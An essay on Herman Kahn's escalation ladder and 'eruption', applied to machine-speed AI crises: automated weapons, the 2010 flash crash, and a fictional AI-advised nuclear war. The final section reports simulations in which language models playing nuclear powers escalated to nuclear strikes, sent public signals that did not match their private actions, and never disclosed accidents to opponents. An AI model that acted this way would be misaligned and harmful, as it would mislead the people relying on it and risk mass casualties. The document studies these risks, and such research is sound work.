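# Herman Kahn's eruption versus escalation and machine-speed AI crises

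## Kahn's ladder and what he meant by eruption

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and governments often escalate to press the other side to give way. The best-known model of escalation is a ladder by the American strategist Herman Kahn (1922–1983), whose 44 levels run from a crisis confined to words to uncontrolled nuclear war. Kahn also used the word "eruption" for a sudden move to large-scale war, which may skip the levels in between. Writers on military AI have since raised a similar worry, that automated systems reacting to each other could turn a crisis into a "flash war" before people can intervene. Such a war could be an eruption in Kahn's sense or only a very fast escalation, depending on what he meant by the word.

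Kahn was a physicist and mathematician by background. He spent eleven years studying the relations between weapons and strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. He then founded the Hudson Institute, a research centre near New York. In his first book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he discussed the conduct and aftermath of a nuclear war so coolly that many readers thought he was a monster. When *On Escalation* came out in 1965, the reviewer for The New York Review of Books found him mellower and thought he was deeply troubled by the conclusions of his own analysis.

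The problem Kahn was working on grew out of American promises to defend other countries. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles could threaten to answer an attack by retaliating "massively", and people believed him. Ten years later, another RAND strategist, Bernard Brodie, judged in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965), the threat to start a general nuclear war over anything short of a direct strike on the United States was no longer credible. That left the threat of a smaller act of force that might grow. A government making such a threat needed some idea of what the smaller acts were and how likely they were to stay small.

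### The ladder

Kahn's escalation ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups. Six thresholds separate the groups, and both sides could be expected to notice when they crossed one. In a passage that the Hudson Institute has reprinted, Kahn called the ladder a methodological device that set out a strategist's options in a two-sided confrontation. He added that it showed many fairly continuous paths between a low-level crisis and all-out war, and that nobody was bound to follow any of them. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) likewise stresses that he did not mean it as a rigid template for every crisis.

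| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold at its upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force, dramatic military confrontation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
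| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A warhead on an empty desert, tit-for-tat reprisals | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Strikes on missile forces that spare cities | City destruction |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | "City trading", spasm war | None |

The "central sanctuary" is the homeland of each main power, and central war is war in which those powers attack each other's homelands or long-range nuclear forces. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", is below the line of no nuclear use even though it involves nuclear weapons. According to the extracts from the book in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, Kahn had in mind one or two weapons that went off by accident, or that somebody passed off as an accident, and he supposed that both sides might accept this as a limited episode. He considered the nuclear threshold, also called the firebreak, the clearest line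 once a war had begun.

Kahn used so many rungs to challenge the common view of nuclear war as a single event. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after rung 15. Many readers disliked this because somebody might start a small nuclear war if it seemed manageable.

On this scale the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most dangerous confrontation of the period, reaches only rung 9, a "dramatic military confrontation". President Kennedy announced the discovery of Soviet missiles on the island and a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. In those six days each government could send letters, watch what the other's ships did and wait for a reply. Brodie noted that the Soviet leaders had correctly assumed from the start that the Americans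 would not open fire without further warning if they found the missiles. A British Foreign Office official told him that, on hearing Kennedy's speech, the whole office expected Soviet troops in West Berlin the next day, which would have been a jump, but neither side made one.

### What an eruption is

Kahn's ladder has no separate rung for eruption. His shortest definition of the word, from the early 1960s, was escalation to central war, but in practice he used it more loosely. In the extracts on Baloogan Campaign Wiki, a low-level crisis may get out of control and erupt into all-out war, while an attack on a city, high up the ladder, might not lead to an eruption if both sides' deterrents were firm enough. At rung 40, when a central war is well under way, one side may suddenly fire a large number of missiles at civilian targets "in either inadvertent or deliberate eruption".

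So an eruption can be a government's deliberate choice rather than a mistake. It can also follow a climb up the ladder. Kahn described contests in which each side keeps outbidding the other, rung after rung, until they erupt into a central war that neither side intended. The contrast between eruption and escalation is useful, but the two are not strict opposites, because an eruption is itself a kind of escalation.

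An eruption is distinguished by the size of the step rather than its speed, although the word suggests both. Two powers might climb twenty rungs in an afternoon, each responding to the other's last act. This would be fast escalation, because the intermediate steps all happen, even though leaders have no time to deliberate at each one. A government might also deliberate for a month and then launch a disarming strike in a quiet week, which would be an eruption without haste. Kahn considered both fast escalation and eruption when he discussed the risks of responding too strongly to a provocation. The opponent might not realize how little margin was left, so that the next few rounds led quickly to war, or the crisis might erupt at once, with no further rounds.

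Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, lists eight factors by which Kahn judged the degree of escalation in a crisis. They include both "apparent closeness to all-out war" and "likelihood of eruption," so Kahn evidently considered the two distinct. A crisis could be low on the ladder and still be liable to erupt. The other six factors are provocation, precedents broken, resolve or recklessness shown, damage, effort, and the threat that the other side intends or perceives. The list does not include how fast the steps are coming.

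The two sides may also judge the size of an escalation differently. Krepon's main complaint against Kahn and his contemporaries is that they presumed Soviet planners would respect the rungs, an assumption that turned out after the Cold War to have been badly mistaken. Brodie had observed in 1965 that Soviet leaders still appeared to assume that any open fighting with the United States would turn almost immediately into general war. If so, a move that an American president saw as one more rung might have looked to Moscow like the start of general war. Kahn allowed for part of this. He thought it mattered a great deal whether two powers approached a threshold slowly, and so had a chance to establish it between them, or crossed it suddenly without knowing it was there. *On Escalation* also has a chapter on the defects of the ladder metaphor. But a reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1965) was probably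 right that Kahn paid too little attention to who was fighting whom, and why.

### How an eruption could begin

The simplest cause is an accident within one side's own organisation, such as an equipment failure or a misunderstood order. Kahn was wary of treating the accident as the whole explanation. A stray missile that starts a war at the height of a crisis might lead only to an apology and an inquiry in a calm year, so whether to blame the missile or the crisis is partly a matter of choice. He expected the risk to grow as nuclear weapons spread to armed forces with different standards of training and discipline. But Kahn (1962) pointed out in *Some Problems in the Near Future* that a mistake need not set off a chain reaction, and that every small accident would also create pressure to reform the system.

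A third party might instead start a war between two other powers, which Kahn called catalytic war. In his 1962 example, a country loses two cities to missiles from unidentified submarines and cannot tell which of several nations fired them. If one enemy is the obvious suspect, the real attacker is even safer. Kahn also imagined a large power faking a missile launch by a small neighbour as an excuse to disarm it.

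War can also begin without a fault or an outsider, when each side misreads the other's precautions. One government, uneasy, takes a step to protect itself, perhaps by putting its bombers on alert. The other reads the alert as preparation for an attack and takes precautions of its own. These seem to confirm the first government's fears, so it does more. In Kahn's account, the signals can multiply this way until the two sides pass a point of no return, though no one on either side has decided on war.

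Kahn added that a war was no longer unintended if at some moment the leaders had a clear opportunity to stop and consciously went on. He conceded that intention nearly always plays some part, because it is very hard to think of a long escalation in which nobody ever means to escalate. This is close to what is now called inadvertent escalation, in which people act deliberately but do not expect or intend the escalation that results. Kahn used "inadvertent" more broadly to include plain accidents as well.

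The same spiral becomes much more dangerous when firing first brings an advantage. Strategists of the time spoke of the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Each side has forces that a first strike could largely destroy, so each fears that the other will strike, mainly because the other is afraid of being struck. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units of whatever it values if the enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. Striking first then gives the smaller expected loss only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. But if the enemy's missiles stand in the open, so that a first strike would catch most of them and cut the loss from 60 to 10, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. The enemy can make the same calculation, and knows that its opponent has made it.

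These figures are only an illustration, but Kahn did measure stability partly this way, by how much better off a side would be if it struck first than if it waited. The situation was safer if one side became indifferent between the two, and safer still if both did. He placed this case on the border between intended and unintended war, because the attack is deliberate but each side wants it only out of fear of the other. He distinguished it from a slower case, in which each side expects to have to fight eventually and plans an early strike, but has months or years to think. With surprise attack, the leaders believe they have minutes. Kahn also worried that leaders who remembered the exposed forces of the 1950s might still feel tempted to strike first after their missiles had become safe from attack.

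Lastly, a leader may not want to use the lower rungs. Someone "irresponsible, desperate, or determined", in Kahn's words, might see no reason to waste time on them and launch a disarming attack, presenting the world with an accomplished fact. Other nations would be indignant, but they would be unlikely to start a nuclear war to avenge the attack. Better communication between the two capitals would not help much in this case, because there is no misunderstanding to clear up.

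### Fear of eruption on the low rungs

No crisis between nuclear powers has erupted in this sense since the Second World War, and in Kahn's theory the possibility matters mainly because governments fear it. He wrote in *On Escalation* that the middle and upper rungs "often cast a long shadow before them". In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) argues that either side in a typical contest could win by increasing its effort if the other did not match the increase, and that the extra effort would often be small compared with the gain. Governments therefore hold back because they fear that the opponent may react, and react too strongly.

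A government can use the risk of eruption in bargaining. If nobody believes its threat of all-out war, it can warn instead that the crisis may get out of hand, which is easier to believe because nobody would have to decide on it. It can also deliberately increase the danger, for instance by putting its forces on an alert that makes accidents more likely. The side that fears an eruption less, or has less to lose from one, gains a bargaining advantage even if neither side comes near the upper rungs of the ladder.

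Kahn argued that when both sides have secure forces, each crisis is less likely to erupt, so governments may feel free to have more crises, which can raise the overall risk. To use invented numbers again, two confrontations with a 3 per cent chance of eruption each carry a combined risk of about 6 per cent, while ten with a 1 per cent chance each carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. This is presumably why he warned, in a passage highlighted by The New York Review of Books, that relying even on "slow, rung-by-rung escalation" was a dangerous strategy.

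Kahn deals with time most directly when he writes about mobilization. In 1962 he remarked that any country that wanted to escalate a quarrel rapidly to large-scale violence still had to assemble, move and supply its forces, and that the effort and delay were "built-in safety features". Nuclear weapons would remove these, and he thought even a dispute over fishing rights might then lead a country to use a weapon or two early as a demonstration, the modern version of a shot across the bow. He returned to the point in *On Escalation*, in a passage included in the Hudson Institute's extracts. A conventional war on the largest scale needs the labour of the whole population, so a society's reluctance to be roused acts as a brake. A nuclear war needs only the weapons that are ready, and he says the remaining restraints are chiefly intellectual, ethical or doctrinal.

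This seems right as far as it goes, though mobilization did not always slow a crisis. In the summer of 1914, mobilization timetables put governments under pressure to move before their neighbours did. The word "eruption" also tends to conflate the size of a state's steps with how quickly they follow one another, and removing the need to mobilize affects both. A state can then take a larger step, from peace to mass destruction with nothing visible in between, and it can take its steps in quicker succession.

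### Schelling and Brodie

Kahn's phrase for escalation, "competition in risk-taking", came from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope rather than to the sharp edge of a cliff or a ladder with rungs. One can stand on the slope with some risk of slipping, and it gets steeper further down. Two rivals tied together on it can threaten each other without either having to threaten to jump. When one steps down, the risk grows for both, and the one less able to bear it gives in. Such threats work only because neither rival fully controls whether they slip.

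Kahn's fear of eruption looks similar to Schelling's slope. At each rung of the ladder, a government chooses its act but also accepts some chance of an eruption it did not choose. Schelling's kind of bargaining, however, works only if the rivals have time to notice the risk rising and step back before anyone slips.

Brodie objected that people had come to exaggerate the chance of slipping. He had two kinds of reason, one of them physical. Both powers were hardening, hiding and moving their missiles, so the main motive for a sudden attack, destroying the enemy's forces before they left the ground, had been declining for years. The reciprocal fear declines with it. In the arithmetic above, this pushes the 10 back up towards 100.

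Brodie's other reason was that wars begun by pure accident, or by an officer's unauthorized act, were hard to find in the historical record. Hitler misjudged Britain and France in 1939, and the Americans misjudged China in Korea, but both had knowingly taken a large risk. Brodie was most struck by how far the two sides in the Korean War had kept its escalation under control. He observed that officers are trained above all to obey, and that mutinies like that of four French generals in Algeria in 1961 were rare and soon collapsed. He even doubted that the use of nuclear weapons would set off automatic escalation, because he thought people are less likely to use a weapon by reflex if they dread it.

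Brodie's argument was partly advocacy. He wanted NATO to keep the option of using small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and a low estimate of the risk of uncontrolled escalation made that option look better. Twenty years without a skirmish between American and Soviet troops is also a short record for judging the risk of something that could be disastrous if it happened even once. The Cuban missile crisis can be read as evidence for either side. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without permission from Moscow, the sort of act Brodie thought improbable. But Kennedy did not retaliate, and the crisis ended the next day.

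Kahn was closer to Brodie than his reputation suggests. He thought that governments with reliable command of their forces would be extraordinarily careful after a first nuclear exchange, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely at the second or third use than at the first. He even thought the two sides might settle an eruption by negotiation. He also believed that opinion had shifted. He supposed that most people in an audience around 1960 would have expected the president to answer a Soviet strike that destroyed New York with some kind of massive response, without any further word to Moscow. By 1965, when he did ask, the great majority told him that the president would use the Hot Line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow, to find out what had happened.

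Like Brodie's case, which he called "entirely reasonable," that answer assumes that leaders can usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack. In October 1962, they had most of a week to make that judgment.

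## How automation could skip or compress the steps of a crisis

Leaders who see only the start and the end of an escalation may not be able to tell an eruption from a fast climb through all the rungs. Suppose a naval standoff turns into a missile war in ten minutes. One fleet may have fired everything it had at the outset, which would be an eruption. Or the two fleets may have gone through jamming, warning shots, the loss of a drone and the sinking of a patrol boat before anyone on shore had read the first report. More time could let somebody stop a fast climb partway, but it would help prevent an eruption only if it changed the decision to start one.

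In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, applies Kahn's ladder directly to AI. He argues that AI adds new rungs and "potential shortcuts up (and down) the ladder", and that it may lead a state to misjudge which rung its opponent is on. He borrows Kahn's phrase "fear of eruption", but his main subject is inadvertent escalation. He tends not to distinguish between skipping rungs, as a shortcut would allow, and climbing them faster, as in his warning that AI leaves less time for de-escalation.

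Most other writers make a similar point without Kahn's vocabulary. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) traces the term "flash war" to a 2017 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The American analyst Paul Scharre brought the idea to a wider audience in *Army of None* (2018), where he compared military systems with the trading programs that can make a stock market plunge within minutes.

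### Weapons that respond to each other

Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. Price and colleagues describe a rapid-firing gun on American warships that shoots down incoming aircraft and missiles. A person decides when to switch it to automatic, but it then fires at whatever it detects as a target, friendly or not. One such gun is unlikely to start a war, but there is a danger when both sides have automated systems and each system's response triggers the other's.

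A drone might stray too close to a foreign ship, whose defences shoot it down. Other drones in the group treat the shot as an attack and fire on the ship. The ship's side then launches an automated cyberattack on the network that controls the drones. Up to this point, the crisis is a fast climb. But some nuclear powers use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, and Johnson points out that even a mistaken attack on such a system could make a country fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it used them at once. If that country's leaders then order a nuclear strike, the fast climb has led to a jump.

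In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton suggest that the systems would not hold back because their designers will probably have built them to win the engagement. They compare the result to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is each player's better choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Software can select a target in a fraction of a second, but missiles still need time to fly, and launchers run out of them. Exchanges at full machine speed are therefore most plausible in cyberspace, in jamming, and between weapons that are already close together.

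Speed can raise the risk of a major attack by fitting more exchanges into the same period. Suppose, as an invented example, that each exchange between two automated forces has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off such an attack. With one exchange in ten minutes, the risk over those ten minutes is 0.1 per cent. With one exchange every 0.6 seconds, there are 1,000 exchanges in ten minutes. If they are independent, the chance that none of them sets off an attack is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the risk is about 63 per cent.

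Each exchange is no more dangerous than before. At the slower rate, 1,000 exchanges would carry the same 63 per cent risk if nobody intervened, but they would take almost seven days, and somebody probably would intervene in that time. The 63 per cent figure also depends on the strong assumption that the exchanges are independent. If the 0.1 per cent were instead the chance that the software had a hidden flaw which any exchange would expose, the first exchange would show whether the flaw existed, and the total risk would stay at 0.1 per cent. The risk might also grow with each exchange as the fighting intensified.

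Now suppose that the systems can conduct the small exchanges themselves but an officer must approve the major attack. On average, the systems will recommend one major attack in the ten minutes, so the officer has some time to consider it. If the officer wrongly approves one recommendation in a hundred, the risk falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the officer approves half of them, the risk is about 39 per cent, and if the officer approves all of them, it remains 63 per cent. Human approval can therefore remove most of the danger, but only if the officer is willing and able to refuse, in the middle of a battle in which hundreds of exchanges have already taken place.

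Most of the major powers have promised to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists France, China, Britain and the United States among the states that have ruled out giving AI the key decisions. Russia's position is less clear. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Even so, the promises address the risk of a fully automatic nuclear war well, but they are less effective against a conventional flash war that leaves leaders with a nuclear decision they never expected to face.

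Fast conventional fighting could also weaken human control of nuclear weapons indirectly. Horowitz suggests that a government might fear losing a war too quickly to make a reasoned choice about using nuclear weapons. It might then authorise commanders in advance to use them, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Its leaders would still have made the decision, but before the crisis and without knowing the facts. Fear of rapid escalation could therefore make it more likely that a crisis skips steps. Horowitz adds that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat under time pressure, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

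Military competition also creates pressure to drop human approval. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. That may be true of a battle, but a rapid victory over a nuclear power could provoke the response the winner wanted to avoid. Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) is more cautious about speed. According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), it argues that fast autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first, but that doubts about how its own weapons would perform and how the enemy's would respond could also deter it.

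### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton treat this "flash crash" as a warning of what military systems could do, and blame it on high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. The official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission gives a more specific account.

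According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the crash started with a fund manager's program for selling a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth because too few longer-term investors wanted them.

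At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased after the pause, buyers came back and the price began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51.

The official lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), first discuss the large automated order, then its interaction with other programs. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the audit trail of E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. If anything, this makes the military comparison more uncomfortable, because one badly designed order could upset the whole market without any program malfunctioning.

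The index fell quickly but passed through all the prices in between. Some individual shares skipped prices and traded for a penny when the only remaining bids were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

War differs from the flash crash in ways that mostly make it worse. The exchange could stop all trading at once, whereas no authority can suspend both sides of a war. The exchanges also cancelled nearly 21,000 erroneous trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, but nobody can undo a missile strike. A falling price attracts bargain hunters, who help to stop the fall, but a growing battle has no obvious equivalent. Five seconds was enough for traders and their programs to place new orders, but it would hardly be enough to reach a president by telephone. The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can quickly produce a result that none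 of their owners wanted, but it is little evidence of how often armed forces would allow the same thing to happen.

### Advice to strike first

As Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) observes, much military AI shapes how people interpret information, set priorities and use their authority. It does not fire weapons itself. In the journal *PRISM*, Price, Walker and Wiley, all serving American officers at the time, described a fictional war in which people approve every attack.

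In the story, the United States and China have each given their leaders a decision-support system, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends actions. Neither system can order lethal force. But China has linked its system to logistics, cyber, space and power networks, so the software can raise their readiness without human approval.

At 4:35 one morning in May 2024, a Vietnamese fishing vessel in the South China Sea collides with and sinks a Chinese ship carrying a secret weapons package. Ten minutes later an American carrier group happens to enter the region. At 4:47 the American system reports Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and a surge of power at weapon sites. By 5:00 American commanders and the White House are discussing a response, and at 5:05 the Chinese system flags the resulting increase in American military communications.

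At 5:15, American leaders follow their system's advice and order a show of force to deter a Chinese attack. The Chinese system treats it as preparation for an American attack and recommends a limited first strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders approve the strike at 5:20. Seven seconds later, the American system reports that hypersonic missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24, the two sides have stopped fighting and millions of people are dead.

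The first 40 minutes are a faster version of the spiral of precautions that Kahn described. Even the Americans' attempt to deliberate adds to it, because their messages look like preparations for war. At 5:20, the size of the step matters more than the pace. China goes from facing a show of force to attacking bases in several countries, with no steps in between, and the United States then crosses the nuclear threshold. Both decisions rest on the old reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which the software has turned into a recommendation. The conflict stays short of central war because neither side attacks the other's homeland, but it is an eruption in Kahn's looser sense.

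Price and colleagues wrote the story to make a point, and it cannot show how likely such a war is. The hardest part to believe is the American leaders' decision to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons because their software predicts that China will reply only in kind. Price and colleagues respond that people judge rare disasters badly, take greater risks when short of time, and come to trust software that usually works. They cite an investment firm, the Man Group, which at first quarantined a trading system because its engineers could not explain the trades, then adopted it after it made consistent profits in test runs. But a fund can check its software against thousands of trades, while a government has no comparable record of nuclear crises, so a sensible government would trust the advice less.

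There is better evidence that people defer to machines. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is a counterexample, because in 1983 he correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new, and thinks people may then distrust it too much before they learn from experience how far to trust it. He also doubts that leaders will give up their freedom to act, because they want to control escalation themselves. He concedes that nobody yet has the evidence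 to settle the question.

Long before AI became a concern, missiles had cut decision time to minutes in the last stage of a crisis, after a launch. Automation could also shorten the earlier stages, in which governments sent letters and watched ships during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the *PRISM* story, only 45 minutes pass between the collision and the first order to attack. Horowitz thinks other fast weapons could have similar effects, but that AI is distinctive because it combines speed with the temptation to hand over judgement to machines.

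AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz points out that if software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have longer to consider whether the warning was false, which seems a real benefit in the last minutes before a possible nuclear response. But developers would have to train such software largely on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and a faster warning does not help if it is wrong and people believe it. Earlier warning also would not restore the earlier stages of the crisis if both sides used their better information to act sooner. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that AI tools may at first sight give commanders more time, but expects a faster pace of war to take it away.

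### Signals that arrive too late

A government that wants to limit a war has to show that it will fight if it must but is holding back for now. Johnson argues that this double message is already hard to send, and that time pressure in a machine-speed crisis will filter out its subtler parts.

Restraint is especially easy to misread because it often means not doing something. Suppose a navy stops firing for five minutes to show that it wants a truce. The other side's software, trained to predict attacks, may classify the lull as reloading and recommend striking before it ends. Or the software may classify the lull correctly and still act too soon. If a message takes 20 minutes to draft, translate and deliver, 2,000 exchanges take place before anyone reads it, at the rate in the invented example. By then the proposal may refer to a ship that has sunk, and the recipient may conclude that the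 sender was lying.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed to attack a Soviet anti-aircraft site if it shot down a U-2. When one was lost over Cuba later that week, a pause to interpret the event allowed Kennedy to hold back. An automated system with the same rule would have attacked, and Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether the attack on their soldiers was a reprisal or the start of an invasion.

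Automatic responses can in principle make signals clearer. Johnson takes from Schelling the argument that an opponent who knows a response is automatic has less reason to test the other side's nerve. This works only if the opponent knows the rule and believes the machine will follow it. Governments usually keep such rules secret, and Price and colleagues doubt that even the designers of advanced systems could fully explain the systems' outputs. Even when the threat is clear, nobody can reconsider an automatic response if the provocation turns out to be a mistake.

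Johnson acknowledges that his case is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate. People have often misread one another's signals without software being involved, but most of those failures left time for a second message.

### Politics and technology

All three routes require governments that are already hostile to each other. If the drones of two friendly navies fired on each other by mistake, their governments would almost certainly apologise, much as Kahn expected after a stray missile in a calm year.

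The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge tested a version of this objection. Her *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three Cold War cases and concludes that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". In Grauer's summary, political and military leaders chose to develop the weapons, which could then speed up pressures that had other causes. Kroenig is more optimistic in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), arguing that geopolitics matters more than technology and that new technology in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability.

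Talmadge is probably right about why wars grow, but her finding is compatible with the worry about rapid escalation. Accelerating existing pressures can leave leaders no chance to stop a crisis that they would otherwise have stopped on the fourth day. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a related point, that new technologies may upset the expectations and routines that policymakers rely on in a crisis. Talmadge's evidence also comes from a period when people took nearly every step themselves, so it is of limited use for understanding exchanges between machines.

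Her argument is more damaging to the idea that automation alone would cause jumps. In the *PRISM* story, the software recommends a first strike to governments that already expect the worst of each other, and either government could refuse. Kroenig's optimism also depends on politics. An American advantage in military AI may look stabilising to American leaders, but a Chinese leader who expected to lose a fast war might see it as a reason to strike early.

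## Evidence from simulated crises and recent war

Nuclear crises are rare, and historians know of none in which software recommended the moves, so researchers have turned to simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues put language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. That result prompted several later studies, including one based on a version of Kahn's ladder.

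### A tournament on Kahn's ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. The actions came from a list of 30 that Payne adapted from Kahn's 44 rungs. He gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, and the lowest-valued option that used a nuclear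 weapon against an enemy target was 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their values.

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. In all 21 games, a side could win immediately by gaining enough territory.

| Model | Games won, open-ended | Games won, deadline | Games with a move of 450 or more | Games with a move of 1000 |
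|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or above in 95 per cent of the games. That figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of nuclear use, because it appears to include models that chose the options at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than attacks. Payne also built in random accidents that could push a nuclear-level action up by one to three rungs, which could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, at 175, into a strike at 450. Even so, the models were far readier to use nuclear weapons than governments have been since 1945. No model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved some kind of concession.

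GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Its median highest move was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral rights, its written reasoning was that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

This time pressure differs from that of a machine-speed crisis. GPT-5.2 did not have to produce its last move any faster than its first, but it had no next turn, so it lost the usual reason for holding back, which is to keep other options open. A leader who had a month to think but expected to lose the war on the thirtieth day would be in much the same position. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, according to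 the instructions, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

### A jump, move by move

Payne found that the models usually climbed through the intermediate rungs, which is consistent with Kahn's ladder. But he reports that under deadline pressure, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes went directly from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war.

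The clearest example comes from a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a limit of 20 turns. Each model was told that its opponent was trying to overthrow its government. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so. On turn 18, it signalled an explicit nuclear threat (350) but launched a full-scale conventional assault instead (80). On turn 19, losing on territory with one turn left, it signalled and chose an "expanded nuclear campaign" (725), which meant several tactical nuclear strikes and a threat of strategic ones. In its reasoning, it described the strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed area. Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional effort. A random accident then raised GPT-5.2's move to 1000, and the game ended.

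The step from 80 to 725 skips eight rungs, or four if measured from the nuclear deployment on turn 17. Either way, it is a large jump and an eruption in Kahn's looser sense. But the model chose 725, not strategic nuclear war, and the accident raised its move the last three rungs to 1000. The only other time GPT-5.2 reached 1000, it had chosen 950 and an accident again raised the move.

Gemini did choose 1000 once, on the fourth turn of another game, but according to its reasoning, its opponent was already using nuclear weapons. Payne does not list Gemini's own earlier moves. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a model can choose to skip many rungs, but weaker evidence that one will go from conventional war to destroying cities in a single deliberate step.

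Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. That may be so, but the model's stated reasons can be explained without it, because a side that is losing on the second-to-last turn has a motive to gamble whatever its reputation. GPT-5.2 also gave an accurate warning on turn 19, but signals arrived a turn late, so Gemini could not have seen it before the strike.

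In Payne's tournament, 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. The model responsible had information that its move was unintended, and its instructions invited it to consider saying so, but no model ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Many in Kahn's audiences by 1965 hoped that leaders would use the Hot Line before retaliating, but in these games having a way to communicate did not clear up the misunderstandings.

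### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game may explain some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more violent its action was. A model could destroy its opponent's cities and win the game, but most leaders would not consider that a victory.

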